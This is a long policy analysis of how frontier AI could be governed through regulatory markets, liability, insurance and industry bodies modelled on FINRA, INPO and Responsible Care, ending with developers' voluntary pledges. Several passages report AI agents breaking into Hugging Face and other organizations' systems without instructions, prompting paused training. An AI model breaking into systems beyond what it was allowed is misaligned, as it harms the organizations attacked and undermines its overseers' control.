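In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to study whether regulatory markets would make AI safer. They assumed that developers and private regulators gradually copy whichever behaviour has the highest payoff. Developers can be safe, reckless, or safe only when their regulator is thorough. Regulators can pay for thorough inspections or do cheap ones that miss reckless behaviour. The government rewards the regulators and sometimes discovers what they missed.

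The results depend on how the government pays the regulators. Paying them a bounty for each reckless developer they catch fails once developers adjust to their regulator. Suppose that a thorough inspection costs 2 more than a cheap one and the bounty is 5. A thorough regulator earns no bounties because its developers behave, so it ends up 2 worse off than a lax regulator, which earns none because it misses its reckless developers. Regulators therefore switch to cheap inspections, and developers become reckless.

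Bova and his colleagues recommend paying regulators every time unless the government finds that they missed something. With the same figures, a thorough regulator now earns 5 − 2 = 3. A lax one earns 5 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the government's chance of discovering the recklessness it missed. Thoroughness pays better when

5*q* > 2,

so the government has to discover at least 40 per cent of what lax regulators miss.

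The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences resembles this recommendation, because a verifier keeps its business unless it overlooks a failure. But in the model the government pays the regulators, while under the bill the developers do. A strict verifier may therefore lose its client even though it keeps its licence. The bill also contains little about how officials would discover a missed failure before it causes harm, and Illinois and California have no routine way of doing so. Legislators could add random rechecks to all these laws and still let developers choose their auditors. The state would have to employ people who can repeat a frontier safety test, or borrow them from a body such as CAISI.

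## Liability and insurance

Insurers have to pay for the damage if they overlook a danger, so they have a reason to examine a developer closely even if no official rechecks their work. A licensed auditor that makes the same mistake may instead lose its licence.

Liability insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to pay for safeguards, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $500 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that costs $4 million and halves the risk is worth buying. If the developer then buys insurance for a flat $12 million a year, the safeguard no longer saves it any money, and it may stop paying for it. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging $5 million less to developers that have the safeguard, or by refusing to cover those that don't. The insurer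 can also inspect developers, require them to pay the first part of any loss, and reject claims from those that broke the policy's conditions.

These steps only restore the incentive that insurance itself weakened. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can sometimes do better than liability alone, because developers in a race may take too little care even when they have to pay for accidents. For example, suppose a safety research project costing $8 million would cut expected claims by $3 million at each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $15 million in claims. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund his paper.

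### What a developer can be sued for

Congress has not passed a liability law for frontier models, so American courts apply general liability rules. A person who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under product liability law, even a careful developer can be liable if its product was defective, but courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product.

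Most lawsuits so far concern what chatbots write and what developers train them on. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing methods with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times article. A solar company wants more than $110 million from Google over an AI search summary that invented a lawsuit against it (AI Central's *The coverage gap*). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Websites have long had federal protection from liability for what their users post, but that protection may help AI companies less because their models contribute to the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article.

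The law is much less clear about agents that act on their own. The federal computer crime statute covers intentional access, and it is uncertain whose intention would count when agents break into a company like Hugging Face without instructions. A developer whose customer commits a crime with its model can argue that the customer caused the harm. Trout also thinks developers would probably escape liability when agents from several companies cause harm together, because nobody could trace the harm to one company.

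Politicians disagree about whether to tighten or loosen these rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. On 30 September senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as Grande (2026) reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, from October, none of the competing proposals was likely to advance soon.

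### Harm larger than the company

Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what the company is worth, and no change in the rules of negligence would fix this. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can lose no more than it is worth. If it could halve the risk by spending $3 billion a year, this would save the public $5 billion in expected harm but the company only $500 million. A company that considered only its own losses would not spend the money.

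Anthropic expected to be worth more than $1 trillion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims of a catastrophe would probably recover less than that, because much of a developer's value consists of sales that investors expect in the future, and a catastrophe could wipe those out. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's commentary on the registration statement the company filed in October 2026.

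Insurance does little to close a gap this large. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. In the example, a policy of that size would pay out an average of $20 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the expected harm. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, roughly a ninth of the damage. Trout therefore expects insurance to solve the limited-assets problem mainly for small developers. For large ones, insurers would have to improve safety through inspections, policy conditions and research. He hopes that measures that prevent insurable disasters will also make uninsurable ones less likely.

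The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that only licensing and testing in advance will work, because liability insurance and compensation funds assume somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The argument is strong for the worst cases but weaker for an accident costing $5 billion, which a large developer could pay for and would want to avoid.

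### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most of the insurance market's recent changes concern ordinary businesses that use AI. Their general policies usually neither mention nor exclude AI. According to the Wall Street Journal, the insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks are "silent" in this way.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system able to create text, images, audio, video or code. One version of the exclusion removes cover for physical injuries and for defamation and similar claims, while another removes cover only for defamation and similar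 claims. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion it calls "absolute", which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These filings allow insurers to use an exclusion but do not show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no plans to use its own. In October the largest insurance broker, Marsh, warned insurers that it would advise clients to switch insurers if they imposed such exclusions.

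Insurers worry that many customers will have the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it pays out about $10 million in a typical year. If all the businesses depend on one model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case. Kevin Kalinich, an Aon executive, said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims after a widely used model failed.

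Some insurers sell AI-specific cover instead. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Insurers often set the terms after simulated tests of how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to a private audit. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters, the people who decide whether to insure a customer, also ask for evaluation results, records of tests for bias, rules for human supervision, and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. These documents suit a company that screens job applicants with AI better than a developer that tests a model's hacking ability. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

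### Cover for developers

Developers have ordinary business insurance, but the amounts are small compared with the claims they face. In October 2025 OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money or creating a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

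A year later, developers still could not buy enough insurance. Anthropic warned in its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic incident. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so some of the most feared accidents would be uninsured even with higher limits.

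David Sacks has suggested that insurance could still put pressure on executives. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the White House Accord and the company did nothing, an insurer might refuse to pay for lawsuits against its directors. This would give directors a good reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to prefer that staff not report it in writing.

### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

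A developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can currently go without catastrophe cover. Trout would require the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of it, and would not let insurers exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures. He would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, known as a captive, because that brings in no outside inspector. He thinks a broader requirement for about $100 million of general AI cover would achieve little, because insurers would compete on price and put little work into studying rare disasters.

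Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But that much cover would be hard to buy, because Trout expects the market to fail at much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers refuse. The mutual or pool would probably be the only insurer of its kind, so it could hold every developer to the same conditions without losing customers to a laxer competitor.

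The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It also recommends expanding punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to address catastrophes too large to insure. A court could impose them after a near miss, a smaller accident that might have become a catastrophe. In the trillion-dollar example, no one able to prevent the harm would have to pay for $9 billion of the harm expected each year. If the company had a near miss once every ten years on average, damages of $90 billion each time would make it pay an average of $9 billion a year.

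A court would struggle to justify a punitive award of $90 billion. It would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and the experts on each side would disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of actual damage, $90 billion would be 9,000 times the compensation. Smaller awards could still encourage developers to take near misses seriously, but they would leave most of the gap open.

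### The nuclear insurance pool

The usual model for a shared pool is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made private investment in American nuclear power possible by capping what operators would owe after an accident. The figures for the layers below come from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
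|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for yearly premiums | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Every reactor in the pool, after an accident anywhere | 95 × $158.0 million = $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 per cent | The same reactors, if claims exceed the first two layers | 95 × $7.9 million = $0.75 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed amount |

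The total is about $16.3 billion. Operators pay for the second layer only if there is an accident, so the pool does not need to hold billions of dollars in advance. Supporters say the system gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it protects operators from part of the cost of the worst accidents (Congressional Research Service, 2018). *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on AI developers, points out that a cap on payments does not limit the damage.

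Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes adapting this system to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a defined class of serious accidents, victims could claim only from them, and the law would cap total liability well above what a developer could pay by itself. That works for a start-up, but for Anthropic the cap would have to exceed $131 billion, far more than insurers can cover. A cap at the nuclear level would leave the company with most of its money after a disaster.

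The pool would also be much smaller than the nuclear one. Seven developers paying $158 million each would raise $1.1 billion, and to match the nuclear pool they would have to pay about $2.1 billion each. They could afford that, but an accident serious enough to draw on the pool might also lead governments to suspend similar models, cutting every developer's income just as the payments fell due. If all seven paid equally, the developer at fault would bear only a seventh of the pooled cost, so each would have good reason to monitor the others. Nuclear operators monitor one another through their own inspection body, but they seldom compete for customers. AI developers do compete, so they might hesitate to show each other their unreleased models.

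The government could insure losses beyond what the pool can cover, and Trout suggests charging developers for this in advance, according to their risk. In the trillion-dollar example, the government would cover the $9 trillion that the company could not pay, and a fair premium at a 0.1 per cent risk would be $9 billion a year. This would close the gap completely, and the company's premium would fall if it became safer. But if officials put the risk at 0.01 per cent, the premium would be $900 million, and at 1 per cent it would be $90 billion. Nobody has the data to tell which figure is right, so in practice the premium would be a tax set by negotiation.

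### What cyber insurance shows

The case for insurers rests partly on their record elsewhere. They have funded safety research, written safety codes and lobbied governments to require airbags. Critics cite cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, because the technology changes quickly and one attack can hit thousands of companies.

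Trout points out that cyber insurers have mostly made money. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 cents for each dollar of premiums. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes mainly to the pandemic and the sudden shift to remote work. These figures show that insurers priced the whole market well enough to survive, but not that customers became more secure. Trout acknowledges that insurers also protected themselves with exclusions and low limits for catastrophes.

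The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurers have struggled to price the risk of individual companies, and that AI insurers will find it even harder. Cyber premiums depend heavily on a customer's size and industry, so a company that improves its security may pay almost the same as before. Trout replies that a crude price can at least discourage developers from releasing models too widely or too soon, and that insurers can require specific precautions. Many cyber insurers, for instance, require a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, when a customer's staff log in. This works because the check is cheap, easy to verify and known to help. Few precautions against losing control of an AI agent meet all three conditions yet.

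Nuclear insurers have done better at distinguishing safer customers from riskier ones, despite having very few accidents to learn from. They inspect each site and charge more where they find problems, and their ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's findings. But that regulator also licenses and inspects the reactors, so the insurers never had to judge safety alone. An insurer of American frontier AI developers would have no such agency to rely on, and most of the people able to assess the models work for those developers.

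## Industry bodies in stockbroking, nuclear power and chemicals

Unlike an insurer, an industry association can borrow its members' experts, but it then has to get competing companies to accept one another's criticism. Three American industries have regulated themselves for decades, with very different results. Stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) discusses several plans for an AI body modelled on FINRA. Companies that run nuclear reactors belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and large chemical manufacturers take part in a programme called Responsible Care.

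| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2007, from a body registered in 1939 | 1979 | 1989 |
| Members | About 3,200 firms | Every operator of a commercial reactor | 130 chemical firms in 1990, 160 in 1996 |
| Funding | Members' fees | Members' dues | Members' dues |
| Inspection | Its own examiners | Teams that include other operators' staff | Self-assessment; outside certification from 2005 |
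| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, which closes the business | Reporting a plant to the public regulator | Expulsion, which had never happened by 2000 |
| Public regulator | Approves the rules and hears appeals | Licenses reactors and can shut them | Does not enforce the programme's codes |

### How FINRA polices brokers

In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. One association registered the next year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. FINRA now oversees more than 600,000 individual brokers and their firms. With few exceptions, a firm must join before it can trade securities for the public, so a member that dislikes the rules cannot leave and keep trading for the public.

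FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They look at the firm's accounts, customer complaints and samples of its trades. If they find a violation, FINRA can bring a case before a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

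FINRA does use its strongest sanction. In June 2026 it expelled a New York brokerage and barred its two founders over claims that they had traded excessively in customers' accounts to generate fees (Perera, 2026, *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme*).

FINRA's record of spotting trouble early is less impressive. In 2009 a committee set up by its board found that several people had warned FINRA's predecessor about Allen Stanford's brokerage between 2003 and 2005, years before his fraud of about $7 billion collapsed. More recently, FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG has some interest in finding fault because it advises law firms that work on securities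 lawsuits, but it based its count on public records that FINRA could also have checked, covering complaints, regulatory actions and brokers who came from expelled firms.

These failures look like the leniency expected of an overseer funded by its members' fees, although government agencies also miss frauds. The SEC had also examined Stanford's firm several times.

FINRA's status as an industry association is also debatable, because the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the SEC has gradually taken over decisions the industry once made itself, partly through informal pressure. Cato accepts that some of this was justified, because a body that can shut a firm out of the market has more power than one that publishes advice. FINRA's successes are therefore partly the SEC's, and they are weak evidence of how brokers would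 behave if they policed one another alone.

### The Alpine ruling

American courts have recently limited how FINRA can use expulsion. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, for alleged violations including charging improper fees. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power without proper government control.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with part of this argument. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public authority supervises how the body uses it. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the court thought Alpine was likely to win on this point, but only because FINRA could expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An expelled firm has to close at once and would not get its customers back if the SEC later reversed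 the decision, whereas a fine can be refunded. The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC could review the case, but let FINRA's proceedings continue. Judge Justin Walker, dissenting in part, would have stopped the proceedings too.

On 2 June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal and FINRA proposed rules to give firms facing certain sanctions more time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025). The extra time would protect a firm that FINRA has misjudged, but would also let a dishonest firm harm its customers for longer. An association for a more dangerous industry would need either a public regulator able to review an expulsion within days or some power to suspend a member's riskiest work while the review is pending.

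Legal challenges may next target FINRA's fines. In June 2026 another federal appeals court ruled against Eric Smith, a firm owner who argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the judges also doubted whether FINRA and the SEC can decide such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). In October a broker penalized by FINRA asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own panels at all, as Corso (2026) reported in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*. If the courts required a jury for every serious fine, FINRA would lose much of the speed that makes a private regulator attractive.

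### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission blamed the industry's attitude to safety as well as the equipment, and the electricity companies founded INPO later that year. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. The shared insurance pool described in the previous section adds a financial risk, since every operator has to pay after a serious accident at any plant.

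An INPO team spends about two weeks at a plant roughly every two years. Some of its members work for INPO and others are on loan from different operators, so the people who watch a control-room crew have often done the same job. The team compares what it sees with INPO's standards and discusses the problems with the plant's managers. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO does not make its ratings public, which makes it easier for staff to speak openly to the inspectors. At a yearly meeting, its president presents the results plant by plant to the industry's chief executives, and the head of a company with a poorly rated plant has to sit among colleagues who would share the cost of an accident there. A poor rating also costs the company money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers it when setting property insurance premiums.

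The standard study of INPO is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the chemical industry, notes that Rees found INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The number of times a reactor shuts down automatically because something has gone wrong is a common measure of how well a plant is run. It fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

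For years INPO criticized how Philadelphia Electric ran its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but criticism alone did not get the company to change enough. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's criticism carried much more weight after that. Early in 1988 INPO told the company's board that the recovery plan did not deal with the failings of senior management, and the top executives soon left. The plant did not begin to restart until 1989.

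INPO's peer pressure had therefore failed at the plant that most needed it. Private ratings shame executives who care what their peers think, but Philadelphia Electric could ignore them as long as its reactors kept running. Once the NRC's order stopped its income from the plant, the company had a reason to seek INPO's approval.

INPO can also call on the regulator directly. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. INPO seems to do this very rarely, probably because operators would hide their problems from inspectors who regularly passed them on. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and operators knew that INPO might turn to it if they rejected INPO's advice.

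### Responsible Care without an iron fist

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In American polls, the share of people with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In the industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. Nash, who compared several trade associations, observes that they have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or does not trust.

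The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program has ten principles and six codes, which together list more than 100 management practices. The codes specify what procedures and specialists a company should have, but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

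Until 2005 each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it often restricts the penalties that rival companies may agree to impose on one another.

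The association relied on persuasion instead. It held thousands of meetings a year, where good companies could identify bad ones, help them, embarrass them if necessary, and share methods that cut waste and costs. This might have worked, but a polluter could also join to improve its reputation and change nothing, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

### What members did about pollution and accidents

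King and Lenox tested this with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Federal law requires plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then calculated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year. A plant's relative emissions are

*relative emissions* = *actual emissions* − *predicted emissions*,

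expressed in standard deviations. A plant that emits more than others like it has a positive score.

Dirtier firms were more likely to join, as were large firms and those with well-known names. Members also improved more slowly. Their relative emissions improved by 0.045 less per year than those of comparable non-members, about a ninth of the typical variation in yearly improvement. A second method, which compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, gave an estimate in the same direction. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, partly because few firms changed their status.

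The contrast is more striking in total emissions, where non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to the companies outside it. They also mention a less damaging explanation for the members' poor results. If members reported their emissions more carefully than others, they would have looked dirtier than they were at the start.

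The hardest problem for any such study is that companies choose whether to join. A company that expects to struggle to cut its pollution may join to get help, which makes the programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying.

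Suppose new rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. Joining brings all of Dow's plants into the programme, including one in Louisiana that the new rules do not affect. If, across many such cases, pollution changes at plants like the one in Louisiana, the programme is probably the cause. This reasoning fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, but that would tend to make Responsible Care look more effective than it was.

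Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining cancelled out more than three years of normal progress. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because results differed in an earlier version of the paper. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* used 2,735 plants, measured pollution per employee, and found no reduction on average and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some calculations. None of these results suggests that membership made plants cut pollution faster.

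The same researchers reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A simpler method, which compares members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year. The two estimates differ so much that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

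The most plausible reason the same programme would prevent accidents but not pollution is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it. It destroys equipment, injures staff and makes the news, so a company has good reason to adopt a better procedure when another member explains one. Legal emissions cost a company very little, and most of the people who breathe them do not know where they came from. King and Lenox add that the industry set up the programme to protect its reputation, which it could also do by changing public opinion rather than its conduct. If this is right, an association can help its members avoid accidents they already fear, but it needs some way to force them to reduce harm that falls mainly on other people.

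### Adding outside certification

The association announced a remedy in 2002. From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited outside firm to audit its headquarters and a sample of its plants, and members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007. This was the change that many critics had asked for. Andrew King has since listed impartial checks among the features that successful programmes share, along with outside coercion and a forum for changing the rules, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

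Two studies then looked for an effect by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

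Both studies could have missed a small effect from certification, partly because accidents are rare. But the design of the audits gives good reason to expect little effect. The auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork can pass. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial described earlier. Responsible Care's auditors, unlike Gujarat's, had no state regulator to report to.

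### The conditions for restraint

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to form an association but only a weak reason to obey it. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 1 and saves the whole industry 20 in lost reputation. If the industry has ten equal members, each gains 2 from the safeguard, so each would pay for it even without an overseer. If it has 160, each gains only 0.125 and would rather leave the expense to others. The exception is a very large company, since one with a tenth of the industry still gains 2. This fits King and Lenox's finding that large and well-known firms were more likely to join. But the example does not explain why those firms should do much after joining, and on average they did not.

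An industry body can oversee its members more easily when they are few and similar. INPO's members ran much the same kind of plant, so engineers from one plant could judge another. They also had less reason to keep secrets, because regulation limited competition between electricity companies. Rees considered the small membership and weak competition important to INPO's success, but neither is essential. FINRA has thousands of members of every size, many of them in fierce competition, and it can still discipline them because the law gives them no alternative to membership.

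The value of an inspection depends on who receives the results. INPO's inspectors know the work and report to people who can penalize a company for a bad rating. Responsible Care's auditors also came from outside the company, but their reports led to few consequences, and the two studies of certification found no improvement.

The threat of expulsion has to be real, as the arithmetic in the first section implies. If a brokerage worth 50 can gain 1 by cheating its customers, a chance of expulsion above 2 per cent is enough to deter it. A chemical company that knows its association never expels anyone has no expected loss from expulsion, however much it values its membership. Expulsion also has to deprive a firm of more than membership itself. An expelled brokerage has to close because the law bars non-members from the business, while a chemical company could have left Responsible Care and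 continued to make the same chemicals.

*Policing pollution*, an early study of Responsible Care from the Australian Institute of Criminology, similarly concluded that most companies may comply voluntarily, but only as long as somebody forces the minority of free riders to comply too. Otherwise the willing companies pay for a reputation that the others can spoil. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also treats free riding as a central obstacle and looks for public policies that could help an industry overcome it.

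Of all these conditions, the evidence best supports having a public regulator behind the industry body. Both FINRA and INPO work beside a regulator that can act on what they find, and at Peach Bottom one public order achieved more than years of private criticism. The Alpine ruling suggests that American law also requires public review before a private body can close a business. Responsible Care had meetings, codes, a damaged reputation to repair and eventually outside auditors, but no regulator enforced its codes, and its members' pollution fell no faster than non-members'.

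Three cases cannot settle the matter, because the industries differ in too many other ways. INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, less competition between them and a stronger regulator. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated the chemical industry and could fine companies for breaking pollution laws, but it had no link to the industry association. A company that neglected the association's codes but stayed within the law therefore risked no penalty from either.

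## The AI developers' own pledges and planned standards body

Frontier AI developers have been making promises to governments and the public since 2023, and in July 2026 three of them began planning their own standards body. Unlike self-regulation by American brokers and reactor operators, these arrangements are not backed by a public agency.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more had joined by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft and publish what their models could and could not do. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer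 protection law, can pursue a company whose public promises mislead its customers.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric for each commitment, giving credit only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

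A company that scored zero here may have protected its weights well without disclosing it. OpenAI topped the ranking, but its agents broke into Hugging Face the following year, so a high score does not prove that a company is safe. The study is better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether most companies had kept their word. It recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

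### Promised pauses and actual ones

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. The company dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

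This condition keeps Anthropic from being the only careful developer in the game described in the first section. But a developer with a long lead gives up little by pausing. The old pledge mattered most in a close race, where the new policy no longer applies.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work a few months later, after their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for several weeks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it also held back its largest planned training run until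 28 August.

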